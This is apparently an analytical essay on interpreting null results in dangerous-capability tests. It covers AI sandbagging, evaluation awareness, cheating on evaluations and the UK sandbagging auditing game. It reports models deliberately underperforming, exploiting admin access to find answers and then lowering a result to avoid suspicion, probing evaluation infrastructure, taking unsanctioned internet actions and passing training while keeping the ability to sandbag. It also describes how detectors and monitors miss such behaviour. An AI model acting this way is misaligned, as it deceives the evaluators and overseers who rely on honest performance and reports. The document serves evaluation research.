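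Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts, and AISI stressed that even this result was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

The reply works for genuine successes, but cheating makes it unclear which successes are genuine. A score is a minimum only after someone has removed the false passes. A 50% time horizon is also a claim about how often Sol succeeds across many tasks. If Sol honestly completed one task that takes people 20 hours, that would show only that it could do that task on that occasion. Even if every success is honest, the horizon estimate can be too high because of luck or wrong task lengths. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate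 goes down to 5 hours.

Testers who know the minimum a model can do still need evidence, such as the record of past elicitation gaps, to estimate how much more it can do. An evaluator who instead bases that estimate on how dangerous the capability would be can no longer appeal to the difference between successes and failures. That difference can justify a larger correction upward than downward, but not counting cheating as success.

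### What cheating is evidence of

To cheat on a software task, a model may have to find and exploit a flaw in the surrounding system, which is a security skill. A run in which it cheats can therefore be a reason to lower an estimate of its ability at ordinary software work and to be more confident that it can break into systems. This doesn't count the evidence twice, because the two claims are different.

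In one AISI evaluation, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered a separate incident in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. A tester who recorded only whether the agents solved the challenge would have missed these actions, which are the more worrying evidence.

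A model that cheats to raise its score is evidently not sandbagging in that run. METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

A clean record is a reason for more suspicion if a model that conceals its misbehaviour is more likely to produce one than a well-behaved model is. METR has some evidence that concealment is possible. Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

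OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Better training could explain the change, but so could Astra recognising the test. If a well-behaved model and one hiding its bad behaviour would both almost always score 0%, the result should barely change anyone's credence that Astra is well behaved.

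## Models that held back without being trained to

The running example uses an invented figure of 10% for *s*, the chance that a capable model holds back on purpose. To find a better one, an evaluator would look at models that nobody has trained to underperform, since those are the models developers usually release. Research on them is growing, but most of it doesn't measure *s*. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique written at AISI, distinguishes capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to do it. Holding back is a matter of propensity, but if a model scores badly because someone told it to, the experiment mainly shows that the model is capable of holding back.

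It therefore matters how far the experimenter caused the underperformance. Experimenters have often made models underperform by telling them to, and sometimes by letting them learn that they would lose something if they scored high. Cases of a model underperforming on an ordinary test without any such instruction or incentive are very rare, and these bear most directly on *s*.

### Underperformance on instruction

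According to Summerfield and colleagues, the term "sandbagging" comes from a paper in which researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it answered readily under control instructions. Summerfield and colleagues object that this is what one would expect if models tend to follow instructions. They are right about *s*, but the result is still useful because a model that couldn't underperform when told to would be unlikely to manage it unasked. It also shows that a developer who wants a low score may need only a prompt.

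*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that clinicians use to detect feigned impairment, which treats a multiple-choice score well below chance as a sign that someone knows the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small language models in the study favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time.

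A model that scores near chance may therefore not be trying. The lopsided spread of answers might be a sign of this, but it would not show why the model wasn't trying, and a confused model can also favour certain letters.

### Underperformance induced by context

In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it, the researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model did worse than when it was not told about the 50% limit, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

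No one told the model to score low, so this result is more relevant to *s* than results from instructed sandbagging. But the researchers gave the model the goal, the threshold and the penalty, so it had only one step to work out itself.

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, tested how much pressure it takes to make a model underperform. Each model could open a file of questions and a file describing the evaluation. In the control condition, the description warned that low scores would trigger "unlearning", training that removes an ability. In a second version, high scores would trigger it instead. In a third, another model repeatedly rewrote the warning to make the target model score as badly as possible.

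| Model and task | Low scores penalised | High scores penalised | Optimised warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, code | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 82.9% | 87.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

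The plain warning had almost no effect. Chaudhary treats the effect as zero, but Llama's arithmetic score fell by 4.4 points, which is nearly four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The optimised warnings had very large effects, but only a very careless tester would leave anything like them in an ordinary evaluation.

On 136 programming problems that GPT-4o-mini had solved in the control condition, its reasoning under the optimised warning showed an intention to underperform, but it still submitted correct code for 86 of them. In one case it said it would cut off the last character of the result, then wrote a function that worked. Llama carried out every plan to underperform that appeared in its reasoning.

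Chaudhary's explanation is that a model that knows the right letter can easily give a wrong one, while writing a deliberate bug takes work. That doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini also gave the correct answer in 78% of cases on a multiple-choice exam in science and mathematics, where giving a wrong letter is just as easy.

A model that intends to fail may not do so consistently. If it spoils 50 of 136 solutions, it still gets most of them right, and no tester would record that as a null result. To fail fifty times out of fifty, a capable model has to hold back competently every time. Llama's results suggest that some models can do this on code, at least under extreme prompting.

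In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) prompted the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to pursue a goal and conceal it from its developers, then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. The model never held back when the questions came without comment. When a note described them as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, it held back on 43% of them. It did so in nearly every case where it accepted the note in its reasoning, and mostly answered honestly where it suspected a trick. After Haroen and colleagues trained it on invented documents that made the note more believable, the rate rose to 96%.

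We can't use the 43% to estimate *s* for ordinary models, because the prompt gave Kimi something to hide. But the contrast with 0% suggests that *s* can differ between tests of the same model. A purist can accept a higher *s* for a test that is recognisably about danger, as long as the reason is that models behave differently on such tests.

### Evaluation awareness

Kimi's behaviour depended on what it thought the test was. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, seems to be common. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in about 29% of transcripts from an audit of the model's behaviour, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

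A figure like that is not a value for *s*. A model that recognises a test has no reason to fail it unless a high score would threaten something it has been trained or told to protect, and most tests reward high scores. According to Chaudhary's summary, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models reasoned explicitly about being evaluated and that this awareness reduced their covert actions. That makes it harder to measure how a model will behave when nobody is testing it, but it isn't evidence that the model hides its abilities.

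Summerfield and colleagues also doubt some of the measurements. In one well-known study, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked which came from evaluations, and the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a network that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is weaker when a model raises the possibility that it is being tested during the test itself, as Mythos Preview did.

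### One transcript in a thousand

The best-documented search for unprompted sandbagging is in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. The company gathered transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, taking all 403 from non-biological tests of the final model and 597 from biological tests of a version trained without the usual refusals. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging, such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above a low threshold and classified one as possible sandbagging.

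In that run, Mythos Preview had to train a model and submit predictions. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code, and built predictors that exploited them. One had an error of almost zero and another had an error of 0.89. Mythos Preview reasoned that a human reviewer might take a near-perfect result as a sign of cheating, and after going back and forth, it submitted the predictor with the larger error.

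The stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating, and Anthropic says this is not a central example of sandbagging if the written reasoning is trustworthy. The task was pass or fail, and by the model's own estimate an error of 0.89 was well inside the passing range, whereas a model hiding a dangerous ability would have tried to fail. A tester who looked only at the score would have credited the model with a success it hadn't honestly earned, as with the false passes in METR's tests of Sol.

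Still, the model estimated what a reviewer would find suspicious and made its answer worse to match, a skill that a sandbagging model would need. Anthropic found the pattern concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models, though it notes that those models may have found fewer opportunities to cheat.

Some of the other 19 cases are also relevant to null results. In four of them, the model found an unfair shortcut, declined to use it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse answer, which scored zero in some runs. The model could have scored higher, but nothing in these cases suggests that it was hiding an ability.

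Anthropic calls the search lightweight, and the grader could detect only what appeared in the transcripts. In a separate test, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. The model succeeded in only 4–5% of attempts, but its written reasoning tended to stay on the main task without naming the hidden one. So the absence of a stated plan is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview had no plan than it would be for a model that writes down all its reasoning.

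Anthropic was moderately confident that the model could not keep secrets well enough to get through its alignment assessment undetected. That confidence was limited partly by a remaining risk of sandbagging, because Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for the tests of secret-keeping. A model that was good at concealment might fail such tests on purpose.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging in a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It also reports that, under pressure, this model complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. This is a reason to worry that the model would underperform when instructed to, but a much weaker reason to worry that it would do so unprompted.

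### Strategy, obedience, role-play or confusion

A model that does worse when high scores carry a penalty may be protecting itself. It may instead be treating the mention of a threshold as a hint about what the user wants. It may be continuing a story, since fiction about machines that hide their abilities is presumably common in its training data. Or the strange prompt may have confused it.

Chaudhary argues that the models were acting strategically and not merely obeying, partly on the grounds that the plain warning amounted to an instruction to underperform and had no effect. But the plain warning only described a consequence, while at least one optimised warning included an order to stay below 10%. If the model responded to the order but not to the description, that fits obedience rather well.

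Another argument rests on 2,419 wrong answers to questions the models had answered correctly in the control condition. When Chaudhary replaced the reasoning behind each one with the model's reasoning from the control condition, 99.3% of the answers became correct. This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but weak evidence about motive. In the published examples, the substituted reasoning already contained the right answer, so an obedient model would also have switched to it.

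Chaudhary also cites the gap between what a model said it intended to do and how it performed, arguing that a model that was only following orders would comply equally on easy and hard tasks. But deliberately failing may be harder on some tasks than on others, so an obedient model could show the same gap.

Finally, Chaudhary observes that the models wrote about preserving their capabilities, not about following orders. But the warnings were full of threats to those capabilities, so a model playing its assigned role would write the same thing. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone in real life.

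They also suggest that researchers could make progress by keeping the structure of an experiment and changing the story. A model that wavers between two desserts under conflicting instructions is formally doing the same thing as one that wavers about shutting down, but nobody finds the dessert case sinister. For sandbagging, researchers could tell a model that scoring above 50% will change the colour of a results page. If the model underperformed as much as it does when threatened with unlearning, self-protection would be a poor explanation.

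In all these cases a capable model fails, so the null result is misleading whichever reading is right. But each reading has different implications for the next test. If models were obeying hints, testers could bring *s* close to zero by removing hints from their prompts and files. Role-play is harder to prevent, because a dangerous-capability test looks like the opening of a familiar kind of story. A strategic model might work out the consequences of a high score on its own, and then removing hints wouldn't help. If models were confused, their failures count toward *e*, the chance that ordinary elicitation fails, and clearer prompts should reduce it.

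### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one would explain it. The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof. Summerfield and colleagues recount that the horse was responding to its trainer's breathing, and they recommend a similar principle of parsimony for AI research.

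The canon seems to favour inability over unwillingness as the explanation for fifty failed attacks. Lacking the skill is enough to make a model fail, whereas sandbagging requires the skill, a goal, recognition of the test and a plan.

This argument counts against strategic explanations, but a model that "will not" solve a problem may have no strategy. It may be obeying a prompt, refusing a request or answering E to everything, none of which takes a sophisticated mind. If the model has solved the same problems under other conditions, as in the experiments on context, or scores far below chance, "cannot" doesn't explain the failure, and the canon can only favour obedience over scheming.

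Grzankowski and colleagues point to another limit on parsimony arguments. A simpler explanation rules out a richer one only if the two compete. An explanation of how training produced a behaviour often doesn't compete with an explanation of what the behaviour is for. For example, a model might learn from fiction how to conceal an ability and then conceal one to avoid a penalty.

Even where the canon applies, it favors an explanation without fixing a probability. A purist can treat the complexity of sandbagging as a reason to keep *s* low, but the canon doesn't make *s* zero. Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming may well be possible. They worry that researchers who fear it, many of whom belong to one close-knit community, will be too quick to see it, which is the error purists warn against.

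### What range is defensible

Here *s* is the chance that a capable model holds back in all fifty runs. Anthropic's one doubtful transcript in 1,000 is a rate per run, so it doesn't justify setting *s* at 0.1%. If a capable model held back in 10% of runs, independently each time, the chance of its holding back in all fifty and producing a null result would be 1 in 10^50. The relevant sample size for estimating *s* is the number of models examined, which is small.

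Haroen and colleagues made one such count before building their own examples. They put 13 open-weight models into scenarios with a clear incentive to misbehave, looked for any that behaved well only because they suspected oversight, and found none. With 0 cases in 13, Laplace's rule gives an estimated rate of 1/15, or about 6.7%, which would make the credence in the running example 9.8%. This estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because the scenarios tested conduct rather than ability, several of the models came from the same families, and with so few cases the result depends mostly on Laplace's starting assumption.

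With the prior at 30% and *e* at 20%, the credence after a null result is 8.2% if *s* is 1%, 10.7% if *s* is 10%, and 20.5% if *s* is 50%. The difference between the first two is modest because poor elicitation accounts for most of the misses. If testers had eliminated elicitation failures, the same three values of *s* would give 0.4%, 4.1% and 17.6%, so the credence depends more on *s* as elicitation improves.

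Nothing in this evidence supports a figure of 50% for an ordinary model under an ordinary prompt. The experiments that found rates that high used extreme warnings or gave the model a secret to keep. A figure between 1% and 10% is easier to defend, though the evidence for it is thin and some of it comes from developers reporting on their own models.

Those reports are more reassuring the more often a search would catch a model that was holding back. Suppose an evaluator starts with *s* at 10% and a search finds nothing. If such searches catch nine in ten sandbagging models, *s* falls to about 1.1% and the credence to 8.2%. If they catch half, *s* falls only to 5.3% and the credence to 9.4%. Searching only for telltale words can miss sandbagging. In one of Chaudhary's experiments, 21% of the sandbagged answers came with reasoning that a language model caught but a list of 22 keywords missed.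 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Researchers can't measure the catch rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them, if any, held back undetected. They need models they know are sandbagging, which in practice means models built to do it.

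## The UK auditing game: telling sandbagging models from weak ones

In December 2025 AISI, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic published the results of a contest that tested whether evaluators can tell a model that is holding back from one that is merely weak. The contest used model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a problem. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as mice and fruit flies that are bred for study. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that the evaluators mostly failed. They had to state a credence for each model, so we can check both which models they got right and how well their confidence matched the truth.

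### How the game worked

A red team of three or four people prepared five language models and chose the tests. Two of the models sandbagged and three were benign. A blue team of similar size received the models and their test results and had to work out which ones sandbagged, without knowing how the red team had made the models. The blue team gave an overall credence that each model was sandbagging, and separate credences for most of the individual tests.

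Both sandbagging models were password-locked, meaning each did worse than it could unless its input contained a particular trigger. The trigger let the red team prove the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, including the InterCode-CTF hacking exercises, where it solved 31% without its trigger and 58% with it. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, where it solved 28% without its trigger and 41% with it. The red team had trained both to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so their mistakes resembled the real mistakes of a weak model.

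A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its trigger than without it, but it didn't have to fail everything when the trigger was absent. So the blue team had to explain middling scores rather than the fifty straight failures that the testers face in the running example.

The red team also tried to make the benign models look like they were sandbagging. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it seem larger than it was. The blue team had open access to Llama 3.1 8B as a known benign reference model. It was not allowed to use comparisons between the five unknown models as evidence, because a real evaluator often has only one unfamiliar model to examine.

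In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The team received no feedback on its performance between the phases.

### Suspicion and accuracy

These were the blue team's overall credences that each model was sandbagging:

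| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team said it was confident that Cedar was the only one of the five models that developers should deploy. A developer who followed this advice would have released a model with hidden abilities and withheld three harmless ones.

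The mean squared error measures how far a set of credences was from the truth. For each model, we subtract the credence that it was sandbagging from 1 if it was sandbagging and from 0 if it was benign, then square the difference. The error is the average of these squares across all models. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The blue team scored about 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, so it would have done better in both by answering 50% every time.

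This measure rewards people for reporting their actual credence. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. But to win the game, the blue team had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, and to support its accusations with clear evidence. Reporting 70% for any model therefore ruled out a win, whether or not that model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say in a footnote that the team probably exaggerated its credences for this reason.

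Exaggeration doesn't explain all of the error in the first phase. If the team's private credence was 50% for each of the four models it put above 90%, its mean squared error falls from 0.63 to 0.31, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The rule also didn't apply to the credences for individual tests. If we count a model as sandbagging on a test only where its trigger raised the score by 10 points or more, the 21 test-level credences from the first phase have a mean squared error of about 0.36. In the second phase, though, replacing the figures above 90% with 50% gives almost exactly 0.25, so exaggeration could account for all of the excess error.

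Purism concerns the credence a person holds, so someone who privately thinks 60% but writes 92% to win a game does not violate it. But a reader who accepts the 92% then has a credence that depends partly on the rules of the game.

Even the team's correct verdict on Oak in the first phase rested partly on the wrong evidence. The team gave 92% credence that Oak was sandbagging on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and only 75% that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises. Of the two, Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking exercises by the game's definition.

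### Why harmless models looked guilty

Most of the first-phase verdicts came from trying different prompts. The team ran the models with sixteen system prompts, the general instructions that precede a task, and looked for surprising improvements. They reasoned that a model whose score jumps when the instructions change may have been holding back. But benign models often improved as much or more, even with prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar improved less than Yew. The team never found a principled way to tell which improvements were suspicious.

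Reading transcripts didn't help either. Cedar imitated a weaker model so well that the team found nothing suspicious in what it wrote. An automated agent that the team used to examine transcripts did flag Baobab, which had answered 49.9% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. The agent suggested that a score so close to half might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong, but Baobab had scored higher on that test than the model the red team made it from. If low and middling scores can both be read as signs of sandbagging, the score is weak evidence of it.

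The most instructive mistake was about Yew, which was in effect the trusted reference model under another name. The team was 95% confident that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues explain that the team expected the unknown models to be more capable than the reference and became suspicious when they weren't. In the earlier formula's terms, the team started with a high prior for ability, so a low score seemed to need a special explanation. This error didn't depend on fear of Yew, so a purist who never lets stakes change credence could still make it by starting from a bad prior.

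The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team trained them to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The team couldn't establish how far to trust them, so it barely used them. That was reasonable, even though the probes happened to be right about Cedar.

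In an earlier practice game, a partly different blue team had done much better. Its credences that the three unmodified benign models were sandbagging were 15%, 15% and 30%, and its credences for the two sandbagging models were 91% and 49%, for a mean squared error of about 0.08. The red team had made only a token effort. The model that scored 91% had learned to underperform from examples of deliberate mistakes, and its errors looked intentional. For example, it left out the last row of a table for no reason. Using the practice game to estimate how reliable such audits are would have led to far too much confidence in the next one.

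### How much a flag should change a credence

The 784 failures in the running example came from 30 capable models that held back, 54 that the testers elicited poorly and 700 incapable ones. Suppose the testers now apply a sandbagging detector that flags 80% of the models that held back. How much a flag should raise their credence depends on how often the detector also flags the others:

| False-alarm rate | Failing models flagged | Flagged models that are capable | Credence after a flag |
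|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 99 | about 29 | 29.6% |
| 50% | 401 | 51 | 12.7% |
| 80% | about 627 | about 67 | 10.7% |

If the detector's false-alarm rate is 10%, a flag nearly triples the credence that a model is sandbagging. If the rate is 80%, the detector flags models that aren't sandbagging as often as models that are, so a flag doesn't change the credence.

In the first phase, the blue team rated one of the two sandbagging models and all three benign ones more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. If those were its true rates, an accusation from this team would *lower* the credence in the running example from 10.7% to 9.0%. But the rates are not reliable. Taylor and Bloom say in a commentary, also called *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, that ten model organisms and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, the blue team's suspicion alone doesn't justify raising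 a credence. A purist also needs to know how often harmless models look suspicious.

*Did you lie?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked models eleven yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three of them, and Llama 3.1 8B to six. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave no false confessions. Llama 3.3 70B's false confessions included imitating a weaker model on evaluations and sandbagging on hacking exercises when it has tools. These come close to describing Cedar and Oak, which the red team built from Llama 3.3 70B. A confession from either would therefore be weak evidence, because the model they came from confesses to the same things without doing them.

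An error rate measured on one kind of sandbagging may not apply to another. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues found that adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can improve a sandbagging model's scores, whereas an honest model's scores get worse. They called this a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the game. For models prompted to sandbag, the best score under noise was typically about twice the ordinary score. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged only 1.09 times the ordinary score on tasks where they sandbagged, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well.

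False alarms can keep useful models off the market and cast suspicion on the rest of their behavior, since sandbagging would be a reason to look for other deception. If evaluators flag nearly every model, developers will also learn to ignore the flags. For a purist, these harms affect how high a credence should be before a developer acts on it, but not the credence itself.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

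Once the blue team could train the models, it relied heavily on a simple procedure. For a given test, it took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the examined model had struggled with, trained the examined model on that transcript many times, and reran the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, most of all where it had been holding back most, so the team raised its credence that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

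The team ran out of time to train any model on a hacking demonstration and never trained Yew at all, so its credence that Yew was sandbagging stayed at 95%. It did train Oak on reasoning and programming examples, but Oak's hacking didn't improve, and the team lowered its credence that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises from 75% to 45%. That drop is justified only if a sandbagging model would be about a quarter as likely as a benign one to show no improvement. But Oak held back only on hacking, so training it on other tasks left the behaviour in place, and the check was very likely to miss it. The team treated the null result as if a miss were unlikely, which is the same mistake as treating a failed capability test as proof that the capability is absent.

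After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 points, whereas its trigger had raised the score by only 13. So training can do more than remove sandbagging, and the size of the gain doesn't show how much a model was hiding.

Training also raised the scores of some benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating moves it had seen. As with the harness that replayed human moves on ARC-AGI-3, these scores are no evidence of what a model could do before training.

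All this makes training an unreliable way to *detect* sandbagging. This is less of a problem for the credence in a hidden capability, because training that brings out a model's full ability lowers the miss rate *m* whether the model was holding back or the testers had elicited it poorly. Taylor and Bloom point out that a password lock is not structurally different from ordinary poor elicitation, since in both cases the model would do better in some circumstance. They suggest that developers may find it easier to train every model before a dangerous-capability test than to work out which models are sandbagging.

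Detecting sandbagging still matters for other decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too. A developer that removes the sandbagging without detecting it misses that warning.

### Training with weak supervisors

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced password-locking as a way to grade elicitation methods. Researchers hide a model's ability behind a password, try to recover it without the password, and compare the result with the model's performance when given the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

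Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. This is compatible with the failure to unlock Oak's hacking, because they trained their models on subjects where the models were holding back, while the blue team trained Oak on tasks where it wasn't.

Good demonstrations may not exist for the abilities that worry evaluators most, because a model might be better at a task than anyone who could write a demonstration. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model, they recovered only part of the hidden performance. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, because the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the good ones. But it worked poorly when the locked model almost never produced a good answer.

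A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues examined evaluators that are weaker than the model they evaluate. According to The Decoder's article on the study, a red team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when its system prompt called for them. A blue team then tried to recover the model's real ability in competition mathematics, science and programming. For supervision it had only GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B, plus ten answers it knew to be correct. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare for them.

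| Training method | Share of real ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | almost none in most runs |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. When a weak supervisor graded the answers, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor rated highly. When the blue team used only the ten verified answers, the model kept sandbagging and never produced correct answers for training to reinforce. Training the model first to imitate the supervisor's answers led it to answer correctly some of the time, and reinforcement learning could then build on those answers. The combination worked even with Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor, although imitation alone had recovered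 only 40% in mathematics.

The results were much worse when the model could tell training from deployment. With the weakest supervisor, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs the model learned to answer correctly during training while remaining able to sandbag afterwards. Researchers have seen ordinary models recognise when they are being evaluated. If such a model had a reason to hold back, this awareness could undermine the removal of sandbagging as well as testing.

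### The effect on the running example

Suppose training the model before testing it reduces the chance of a capable model sandbagging from 10% to 1%, and the chance of ordinary elicitation failing from 20% to 5%. The miss rate falls from 28% to 5.95% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05). After fifty failures, the credence that the model has the capability is 2.5% instead of 10.7%. Among a thousand such models, about 18 capable ones would fail the test, compared with 84 without the training.

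If a purist accepted the higher figure because the test had known weaknesses, they have to accept the lower one once training has dealt with those weaknesses.

Both reductions are assumptions, however, and the one for sandbagging is more doubtful. It holds only if training eliminates nine in ten cases of sandbagging in models that nobody built to sandbag. All the experiments so far used planted sandbagging, and some ways of planting it are harder to undo than others. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock small models that had learned the lock from the start as to unlock those that had learned it in later training.

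Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, planted four kinds of sandbagging in three small models, then tried to undo it by editing the models' internal states as they ran, without retraining. For three of the four kinds, a single edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The fourth kind alters the model's internal state at many stages of its computation, and the same edit failed at every stage they tried. A second technique, which replays the internal activity that the password produces, worked on that kind, and the exact password mattered surprisingly little. The first technique needs examples of the model behaving honestly. Tan and colleagues could produce these because they knew how to unlock the models, but an outside evaluator wouldn't know how.

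A model that came to sandbag by itself might resist training in ways that Cedar and Oak did not. It could cooperate whenever it recognised training, as the model in Ryd and colleagues' last experiment did. But it would probably have to reason about when and how to hold back, and evaluators might catch it doing so. Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about this, because the red team had trained them directly to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues therefore think their models may have been unrealistically hard to detect and unrealistically easy to unlock.

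External testers often cannot train the model they are examining, and it may be impossible to write a good demonstration for open-ended work such as research. Both of the game's sandbagging models also came from the same original model, and all the tests had checkable answers.

If training improves ordinary elicitation as much as assumed but does not reduce real sandbagging, the chance of holding back stays at 10% and the credence after fifty failures is 5.9%. If training works as well on real sandbagging as it did on Cedar, the credence is 2.5% or lower. Evidence from planted sandbagging alone cannot show where the right credence lies between those figures.

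## A model that perfectly imitates a weaker one

Cedar imitated a weak model so well that the auditors saw nothing suspicious in its transcripts, but training brought its hidden abilities back. Suppose instead that a model answers every test item exactly as a weaker model would. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the model is unable to do the task or is deliberately underperforming.

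Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tried to build something close to this in *AI Sandbagging*. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, to fail tests of dangerous capabilities while still doing well on harmless ones. Summerfield and colleagues think this work may show nothing more than obedience. Van der Weij and colleagues also used synthetic data to train password-locked models. These models hid what they knew even on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that was not in the training data. With either method, the researchers could make a model aim for a chosen score, but they report only "mediocre success" at making a locked model give a weaker model's answers.

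Copying a score is much easier than copying a model, because models with the same score get different questions wrong. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 pairs so close in ability that a 40-question test could not separate them. Even these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions across the full set of benchmarks. But a sandbagging model only has to pass for some plausible weak model, not copy a particular one.

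### Lower bounds without upper bounds

When a model succeeds at a task, we learn that it can do at least that much, so tests can establish a lower bound on ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests cannot establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have seen a model's best performance. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new harness, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

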